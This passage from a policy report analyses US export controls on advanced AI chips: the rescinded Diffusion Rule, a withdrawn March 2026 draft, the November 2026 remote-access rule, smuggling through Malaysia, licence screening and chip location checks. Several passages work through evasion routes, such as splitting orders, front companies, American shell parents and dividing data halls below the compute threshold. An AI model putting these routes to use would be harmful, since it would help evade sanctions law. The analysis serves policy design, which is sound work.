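The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May. Two days before that deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Morrison Foerster links the decision to protests from industry and American partners and allies.

The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, which led to the confusion over Chinese subsidiaries abroad. Reuters reported that Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, called the gap "a HUGE problem" and thought Chinese companies had been using it to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, "very likely at scale", though he gave no figure.

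BIS's May 2026 guidance confirmed the licence requirement but did little about chips already delivered. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), genuine data-centre operators that otherwise followed the rules could keep using and servicing their chips until further notice. A Chinese subsidiary that had filled a data hall in Malaysia with chips while the requirement was unclear could therefore keep training models there.

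BIS rescinded most of the rule in November 2026. It kept both the exception for companies that make or store chips and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. American jurisdiction therefore still covers a chip made in Taiwan and sold in Japan, though the sale usually needs no licence.

### The draft of March 2026

In early March 2026, Commerce Department officials were considering a return to worldwide licensing. Bloomberg Law's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that their draft would require American permission for virtually all exports of AI chips. This would let the US government decide whether other countries could build large AI data centres, and on what conditions.

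The draft reportedly sorted orders mainly by size. Orders below 1,000 GB300s would get a simple review. If one company were to hold more than 200,000 in one country, that country's government would have to be involved. The Johor hall is equivalent to about 1,580 GB300s (94.8 million ÷ 60,000), so it would get a fuller review but would not need the Malaysian government's involvement.

The company could have tried to get the simple review by ordering 3,000 H100s through each of two firms, since each order would be below the limit of about 3,800. This would have helped it less than splitting its order under the Diffusion Rule, because both firms would still have had to apply before shipment and officials could have compared the applications. But a front company with convincing papers might prefer the simple review, since officials would probably ask fewer questions.

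The upper limit, about 760,000 H100s, was so high that few companies would have had a reason to avoid it. It was 15 times the Diffusion Rule's allowance for a whole country and larger than Epoch AI's central estimate of the total smuggled into China by the end of 2025. A company planning a project above the limit could have stayed below it by splitting the project between two owners or two countries.

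The draft would have closed the licence-free route through countries such as Malaysia, but front companies could still have applied for licences under false pretences. Because the department never published the text, it is unclear whether officials would have counted sister companies together, or what conditions they would have set on renting to Chinese customers.

The department withdrew the draft on 13 March, about a week after the first reports. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) found only a notice on a government website that the review had ended and the measure had been withdrawn. An administration official described the rule as a draft and the discussions as preliminary. The reason for the withdrawal is unknown, though officials may have expected the same protests as in 2025 or disagreed among themselves.

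### Five more countries on the list

The rule in force since 19 November 2026 goes back to a country list and adds a worldwide control on how data centres use their chips. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". BIS also restored the licence requirements for the countries on the October 2023 list.

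The Johor company now needs a licence for all 6,000 chips. The requirement for the five countries applies to orders of any size, so the company would gain nothing by splitting its order. Before the servers leave, officials can ask who owns the company and who its customers are.

If an American cloud company owned the same hall, the hall's location would not trigger a licence requirement. BIS exempts buyers if they or their ultimate parent have their headquarters in the United States and the exporter reports the shipments. This spares the largest cloud companies much paperwork, but it also gives smugglers a reason to set up an American parent company. The suspects in several of the criminal cases already had small companies in Texas, Florida or California. Whether such a company could pass as a genuine parent would depend on how carefully the exporter and BIS checked it.

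A smuggler could also move to a country that is still licence-free. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. That could be much faster than the two and a half years the EU took over Kyrgyzstan. BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and stricter export rules. A government that wants to keep its licence-free status therefore has a reason to watch its own traders.

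Another part of the rule covers chips that a company designs itself and has a foreign factory make. Factories must presume that certain advanced chips from unapproved designers are controlled AI chips. BIS has reduced the ways to overcome that presumption when the designer is in a country that needs a licence. Without this change, a Chinese company barred from buying Nvidia chips could more easily have ordered similar ones through a design firm in one of those countries.

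### The worldwide control on data centres

The other main part of the rule applies even in countries not on the list. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, or in Macau. The Chinese customer's 2,000 H100s in Johor come to 31.6 million TPP, so exporting them would require a licence for this reason too. Moving the hall to Japan or selling it to an American owner would not remove this requirement. BIS will decide these applications case by case.

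BIS said it aimed to stop Chinese companies from getting around the limits on physical shipments "through remote computing arrangements". In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS credited the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, though BIS runs the controls.

The limit is low for current chips. It equals about 200 GB300s (12 million ÷ 60,000), or fewer than three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. Tencent's contract for 15,000 B200s in Japan is more than 40 times the limit.

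The Johor company might try to stay below the threshold by dividing the Chinese customer's 2,000 chips among three halls. Each would provide about 667 chips, or 10.5 million TPP. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS counts "linked data centers" together if they share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them as a single system. The three halls would therefore have to operate separately, which would make them much less useful for training one large model. A customer that only wanted to run finished models would lose little, since it could run separate copies in each hall.

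A Chinese company could also rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated providers, 7,000 in total, and no provider would exceed the limit if the data centres were not linked. The rule is less clear for one data centre with many small Chinese customers, because BIS's explanation refers in one place to computing power for "companies" and in another to computing power for "an entity". The data centre could rent 700 chips to each of ten customers without a licence if officials count each customer separately, but it would need a licence once it had two such customers if officials add them together.

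BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. It considers them less of a threat to national security. However, a company can use many of the same chips to train a language model. An operator may have as much trouble telling how a customer is using the chips as American inspectors had with exported computers in the 1990s.

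The control also depends on what the exporter knows. Operators, chip exporters and factories have to investigate whether a customer has Chinese owners, but a well-hidden owner could still rent through a front company. Chinese firms can also rent chips in the United States, because the control applies only to overseas data centres. This gap may be easier to manage, since American officials can reach a data centre in Virginia more easily than one in Johor.

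### Chips already in place

The control also covers later changes of use. If the Johor company began with only Malaysian customers and took on the Chinese one a year later, it would need a licence at that point. Data centres that were already providing more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one.

This part of the rule may be the hardest to defend in law. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the new rule narrows, but does not fully reverse, BIS's old position that renting out computing power is not an export. BIS can control the delivery of a chip to a data centre, but an operator can sign a new customer without moving any hardware. Morrison Foerster call some of BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments "contestable".

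Congress could settle the matter with the Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed on 12 January 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), the act would give BIS authority over foreigners' remote use of controlled goods. BIS is taking comments on its own rule until 19 January 2027 and could still change the 12 million limit or how it counts linked data centres.

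For now, BIS warns that existing data centres which continue without a licence will "face future export restrictions". This gives an operator good reason to comply if it expects to buy the next generation of Nvidia chips, but much less reason if it is content to rent out its present machines until they wear out.

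## Does a worldwide licence requirement change the pattern of leakage?

No government has yet enforced a worldwide licence requirement for AI chips. The Commerce Department withdrew its March 2026 draft, and BIS wrote when it rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule that the rule "has never been enforced". The evidence on how such a requirement would affect leakage is therefore indirect, and comes from smaller rule changes, the record of the agency that would run the system, and other remedies.

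### Where the chip trade went after October 2023

The October 2023 rule required a licence to export AI chips to countries such as Vietnam and Saudi Arabia, but not to Malaysia or Singapore. This gave smugglers a reason to switch to the licence-free countries. If they did, diversion should have risen there and fallen in the countries that required a licence.

The criminal cases are consistent with this, because every transit country American prosecutors have named was licence-free at the time. But nearly all the alleged shipments took place after the list grew, so there is no earlier pattern to compare them with. The trade and company figures have the same weakness.

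The clearest sign of re-routing is the $3.2 billion of servers that China recorded as imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025 but Malaysia did not record as exports. Singapore's large share of Nvidia's billings reflects where customers pay more than where the chips go, and Taiwan handles many AI servers as part of normal trade. Thailand appears in only two of the American cases, too few to indicate a trend.

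Companies were also building large data centres in Southeast Asia in these years, partly for Chinese customers such as ByteDance, so the region's server imports would have grown even without smuggling. But data centres cannot account for the $3.2 billion gap in the Malaysian figures, because that gap concerns exports from Malaysia to China, and a server that stays in Johor adds only to Malaysia's imports.

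A proper test would compare server trade with Malaysia and Vietnam before and after October 2023, much as Chupilkin and colleagues compared Armenia with the rest of the world, but nobody seems to have published one. Electricity use offers another check. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, so 100,000 of them need 140 megawatts. If a country imported that many in a year and its new data centres drew only 90 megawatts, about 36,000 chips would be in storage, waiting for installation or no longer in the country.

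Smugglers may have expected a worldwide licence requirement to make their shipments harder. In about three weeks just before the Diffusion Rule's deadline in May 2025, $510 million of Super Micro servers were allegedly sent to China. That was about seven times the average pace, since the buyer's $2.5 billion of purchases over two years works out to about $72 million every three weeks. A front company that expected to get a licence easily would have had little reason to hurry, though the surge may have had another cause, such as the delivery of one large order.

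### Malaysia's permit rule and the weeks since November 2026

In July 2025 Malaysia introduced its own permit requirement for shipments of American AI chips. The permit applies when the chips leave Malaysia, where BIS has no officers at the border and depends on others to tell it about the shipment. An American licence requirement for Malaysia lets officials examine the buyer before the chips arrive.

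The two shipments that Malaysian customs officers stopped in June and October 2026 were worth roughly $25 million together. If the whole $3.2 billion gap consisted of re-routed servers, trade in them averaged $1.6 billion a year in 2024 and 2025, and the seizures equal less than 2% of one year's trade. The permit rule gives officers grounds to detain a shipment, but they still have to find servers declared as ordinary components.

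The seizures also suggest that smugglers were still using Malaysia more than a year after the rule took effect. It is unclear whether they were using it less, because the published comparison of Chinese and Malaysian trade figures combines 2024 and 2025. BIS evidently did not think the permit was enough, since it put Malaysia on its own licence list 16 months later.

It is too early to tell whether smugglers have moved since that list took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule exempts some shipments already in transit for 30 days, according to Morrison Foerster, and customs offices usually take weeks to publish monthly figures. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026) reported that Singapore's government was still reviewing the rule in mid-November. If smugglers are moving, the first signs should be unusual orders from new companies in places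 that are still licence-free, such as Taiwan, or from buyers in the five listed countries that suddenly acquire an American parent company.

### Screening 10,000 applications

How much leakage a licence requirement stops depends on how well officials can identify front companies. Suppose exporters submit 10,000 applications and 1% of them name a front company as the buyer. If officials catch 60% of these and wrongly flag 5% of the honest applications, they will catch 60 fronts, miss 40 and flag 495 honest applications. If they refused every flagged application, they would turn away about eight honest buyers for every front.

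The result depends heavily on how common fronts are among the applicants.

| Share of applications that are false | Fronts caught | Fronts missed | Honest buyers flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6 | 4 | 500 | 1% |
| 1% | 60 | 40 | 495 | 11% |
| 10% | 600 | 400 | 450 | 57% |

The reviewers are equally skilled in every row. If a licence requirement for Malaysia were extended to Germany and Canada, it would probably add many honest applications and few false ones, moving the system towards the top of the table. This is a good argument for a short list of high-risk countries, but a front company in Germany would then face no review.

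Checks can find problems much more often when officials choose their targets. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense export checks find compliance improvements* reports that just under a third of the State Department's checks on arms exports closed in the 2025 financial year had unfavourable results. The share of bad buyers among all arms customers is presumably far lower.

A 60% detection rate could cut smuggling by less than 60%, because a refused front can apply again under a new name. Of 100 fronts, 40 would get through on the first attempt. If every refused front reapplied and faced the same odds, 24 more would get through on the second attempt and 14 on the third, for a total of 78. Officials can prevent this only if they recognise repeat applicants from their addresses, directors or bank accounts. The men behind the failed Thai orders went back to the same seller within about three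 months, using a different company.

Large fronts are also harder to catch, because they can afford a real office and a warehouse. Suppose 90 of the 100 fronts order 200 chips each and the other ten order 10,000 each, or 118,000 in all. If reviewers catch 58 small fronts and two large ones, they catch 60% of the fronts but stop only 27% of the chips.

### What BIS can handle

BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*, so 10,000 more would increase its workload by a third. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reports that BIS handled nearly 38,000 in the 2023 financial year and approved 85% of them. The new total of about 40,500 would be slightly higher, but BIS had more staff in 2023. Tom's Hardware's *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth* cites a Bloomberg analysis that found BIS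 had lost 101 employees, or 19%, since 2024, which implies about 430 remained.

By law, BIS has nine days for its first review of an application. According to CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, other agencies then have 30 days to give their views, and BIS must decide the case or refer it to the President within 90 days of receiving it, with some pauses allowed. Applications took an average of 62 days in 2025. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, contrasted this with 38 days in 2023 and blamed the Commerce Department's current leaders for the increase in a letter to the department (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

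BIS's report gives an average of 60 days for 2024, so most of the slowdown came before those leaders took office. It also cites a 43-day government shutdown in late 2025. But an average of completed applications leaves out those still pending. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) reports a survey of its members, American companies that trade with China. Some had applications pending for one to two years, and only 30% thought that BIS largely or moderately kept to its procedures and timelines. These companies have an interest in faster approvals, and sales to China get closer scrutiny than most.

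Members of the Semiconductor Industry Association waited an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025 for licences to export chips even to allies such as Canada, Japan and the UK, Transport Topics reports. A worldwide requirement would add many more such sales to the queue.

Processing the extra applications would take fewer people than the delays suggest. If an officer spent half a day on each ordinary application and five days on each flagged one, 10,000 applications would take about 7,500 working days a year, or 34 full-time officers, about 8% of BIS's remaining staff. The money may be available, since the *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) requested $239 million for defence-related work, twice the 2024 amount.

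Organisation may be a bigger obstacle. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, has reportedly insisted on examining nearly every application himself. At ten minutes each, 10,000 applications would take him more than 40 weeks of full-time work. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies GAO Says* (2025) reports GAO's finding that BIS had no long-term staffing plan more recent than 2016. Officials told GAO that an unpredictable budget discouraged them from planning beyond the next annual request.

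Site visits would be the hardest part to expand. BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the 2025 financial year, but only 54 of them before issuing a licence. The other 1,786 took place after delivery, when the chips might already have been moved elsewhere. Visiting all 555 flagged buyers in the example would take about ten times as many pre-licence checks as BIS made that year. If BIS visited 54 of the buyers at random, it could expect about six of them to be fronts, and it would have to decide the other cases on documents.

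### The case for licensing every destination

Supporters of wider controls want BIS to know where chips go after the first sale. Tao Burga of the think tank IFP told AI Frontiers, in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, that BIS has no reliable way of finding out. Burga was discussing location checks, but a licence application would provide some of this information by naming a buyer before shipment. BIS made a similar argument for the Diffusion Rule. With a worldwide requirement, officials could compare a new company in Malaysia with applicants in Japan or Germany, whereas under a country list they see only applications for the listed countries.

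The record would contain some false names, as the Super Micro case suggests. Those names would still help investigators, because a false application is evidence of an offence and links the company to an address, a supplier and a purchase. For licence-free sales in 2024, the seller held most of this information and the government had to ask for it.

A worldwide requirement would also leave no licence-free country, so officials would not have to notice that smugglers had moved from Malaysia to Taiwan and then write a new rule. This helps most if moving to another country is easy, as the spread of suspects' companies across Southeast Asia suggests. If smugglers depend on contacts and freight firms that took years to find, requiring licences for only five or ten countries may achieve almost as much.

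Licences also let officials set conditions. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let two companies, in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, import the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The Emirates had accepted American security terms that included removing Huawei equipment, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026). Officials can attach such terms to later shipments only while the licence requirement lasts. According to Warren's letter, BIS has since given G42, an Emirati technology company, licence-free access to advanced chips, despite reported concerns about diversion to China. A government that wants investment or diplomatic support can exempt a country from a worldwide requirement, just as it can remove one from a list.

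### The case against

Saif Khan, who worked on national security under President Biden and later joined IFP, accepted that the March 2026 draft could help control the spread of the technology. But he called its licence requirements "overly broad, applying globally" and feared that officials wanted leverage over allies in negotiations. The reported terms lend some support to this fear, because buyers of the largest quantities would have had to make matching investments in American AI, a condition unrelated to whether their chips might reach China.

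The White House also distanced itself from the draft. According to the Fudan article, one official told Axios that the draft "does not reflect what President Trump has said on export controls". BIS likewise criticises the Diffusion Rule in its annual report, saying it would have "alienated American partners and allies".

Host countries could object to the inspections as well as the delay. The Fudan article argues that American officials might infringe on a host's sovereignty by demanding access to its data centres, including their operating logs and customer lists. The article comes from a university in China, the target of the controls, and the department never published the draft. But the concern is realistic, since China refused American visits to imported computers until 1998. Exempting companies from allied countries, as the Diffusion Rule did, would reduce the conflict but give smugglers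 a reason to pose as such companies.

Opponents also warn that buyers will turn to other suppliers. Imran Khalid, in *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026), cites the US-China Business Council's finding that 82% of companies with stalled applications said a Chinese or other non-American supplier was ready to take the order. That figure covers sales to China of many kinds of products, most of which were already available there, so it is weak evidence of what a Malaysian company that wants Nvidia's newest chips would do. CFR also estimates that Huawei makes far too few chips for many foreign buyers to switch to it soon.

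The supply of Chinese chips may improve, and a buyer that expects trouble with American licences could start adapting its software to them now. Selling American chips freely does not necessarily prevent such a switch in China. Tang and Tran (2026) found in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that allowing sales of H200s did not seem to have changed China's drive to replace American chips. But China has strategic reasons for that policy, whereas a cloud company in Brazil would be more likely to choose on price, performance and delivery time.

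### Notices, sellers' checks and transit countries

BIS could get a record of buyers without making them all wait for permission. In their smuggling study for CNAS, Grunewald and Fist (2025) recommend that companies notify BIS of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership involving controlled AI chips. In the Malaysian example at the start of the report, BIS would have received notices of the sale to the distributor and the resale to the local company. If the parties had complied, it would also have received one when the trading firm in Hong Kong bought the servers. Failing to send a notice would itself be an offence.

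If officials read notices only after the chips have left, they can't stop the shipment. The computer controls of 1998 avoided this by giving agencies ten days to object before a sale. The same rule for chips would spare most of the 9,445 unflagged buyers in the screening example a two-month wait. But ten days is a short time to investigate a complicated company, and a sale to a front company that looked ordinary would go ahead because no agency had objected.

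CNAS also wants chip companies and distributors to investigate their customers more thoroughly and to require the same of the firms they sell to. Sellers know the market, and they can refuse an order on suspicion without justifying the refusal in court. This is how the seller and the chip designer stopped the Thai orders. But a seller loses revenue when it turns a customer away, and Liaw and Chang allegedly undermined Super Micro's checks from within. A duty to investigate works best when the seller expects to be punished for ignoring warning signs. The threat of punishment has grown, as BIS reported $324 million in civil and criminal penalties in 2025, compared with $16 million in 2024.

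American authorities have also secretly put location devices in selected shipments they considered likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). The devices help investigators follow a suspicious order to its real destination. Tracking every server this way would be much less practical, and smugglers who repack the goods can look for the device.

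The United States can also press transit countries to control their own traders. BIS says that recent trade agreements with several countries require them to align with American export controls and cooperate on enforcement. The November 2026 rule reinforces this with threats against countries that tolerate evasion and foreign companies that take part in it. BIS could put those companies on the Entity List.

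Pressure on banks can work quickly. In September 2024, two months after a US Treasury official reportedly warned Indian banks, India's recorded exports to Russia of electronic components and related priority goods fell by 95%. A similar approach to chips would have banks look for payments like the $50 million that Hao Global, a company with almost no assets, received from China. But this would work less well when a purchase seems to be for a real data centre. Governments may also hesitate to act against a trade that brings them investment. And if only one government cooperates, smugglers can move to another country, which is the problem a worldwide licence requirement is meant to solve.

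### Location checks built into chips

Location checks would help officials tell where chips are after delivery without sending someone to every site. In the best-known method, a server at a known place sends a random number to a chip, which signs it with a secret key and returns it. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes t milliseconds, the chip is at most about 100 × t kilometres from the server.

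If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, as one in Johor could, it must be within 200 kilometres of the server. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow response is weaker evidence of location, because network congestion can delay the signal from a chip that has not moved.

The dummy servers in the Super Micro warehouse would have failed this test. Someone can move a serial-number sticker with a hair dryer, but a dummy cannot produce the real chip's signature unless the smugglers have copied that chip's secret key. The genuine servers in China could have stayed offline, but officials would then have seen that thousands of chips registered to one buyer were not responding. That is a good reason to inspect, although chips also stop responding when an honest operator stores them or disconnects a secure data centre.

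CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a study by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen published in September 2026, assessed several methods of tracking chips on accuracy, security and other criteria. It concluded that combining pings with physical inspections would be the strongest feasible system, at a manageable but not trivial cost. The system would produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but the study warns that it has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. The study recommends letting companies try different methods before BIS makes any compulsory.

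Congress may soon require something of this kind. Under the Chip Security Act, as the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026, the Commerce Department would have up to a year to make exporters use a mechanism for detecting diversion of controlled chips. Commerce could choose pings, inspections or another method. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the text calls for "periodic" inspections without requiring surprise ones, so smugglers could prepare the site. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the allegations about the Super Micro warehouse show why surprise inspections matter.

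The act is one of three chip bills in the annual defence bill, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). Lawmakers released the bill's text on 8 December 2026. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote that week, and that the bill would newly require businesses to track their chips. If the final law keeps the one-year deadline, exporters may not have to comply until late 2027.

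The industry disagrees about whether tracking is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the act, says that Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The two statements may be compatible, since a company may be able to build a location check but not to guarantee that nobody will defeat it.

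Privacy is another concern. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the act, replies that companies would hold the location data and contact the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This limits government surveillance but relies on companies to report their own customers. CSET instead proposes that an independent organisation certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid a conflict of interest.

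Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* presents location checks as a way to make up for BIS's limited resources, but investigators must still follow up whenever a group of chips fails to respond or turns up in the wrong place. Former Commerce Department officials have alleged that the department failed to act on evidence of smuggling it already had, according to CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026). If they are right, better information alone would have achieved little.

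Location checks also can't verify who uses a chip or for what, both of which a licence can cover. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats a chip's location, user and use as separate things to verify. If a Chinese laboratory rented a chip in Johor over the internet, the chip would still pass every location check.
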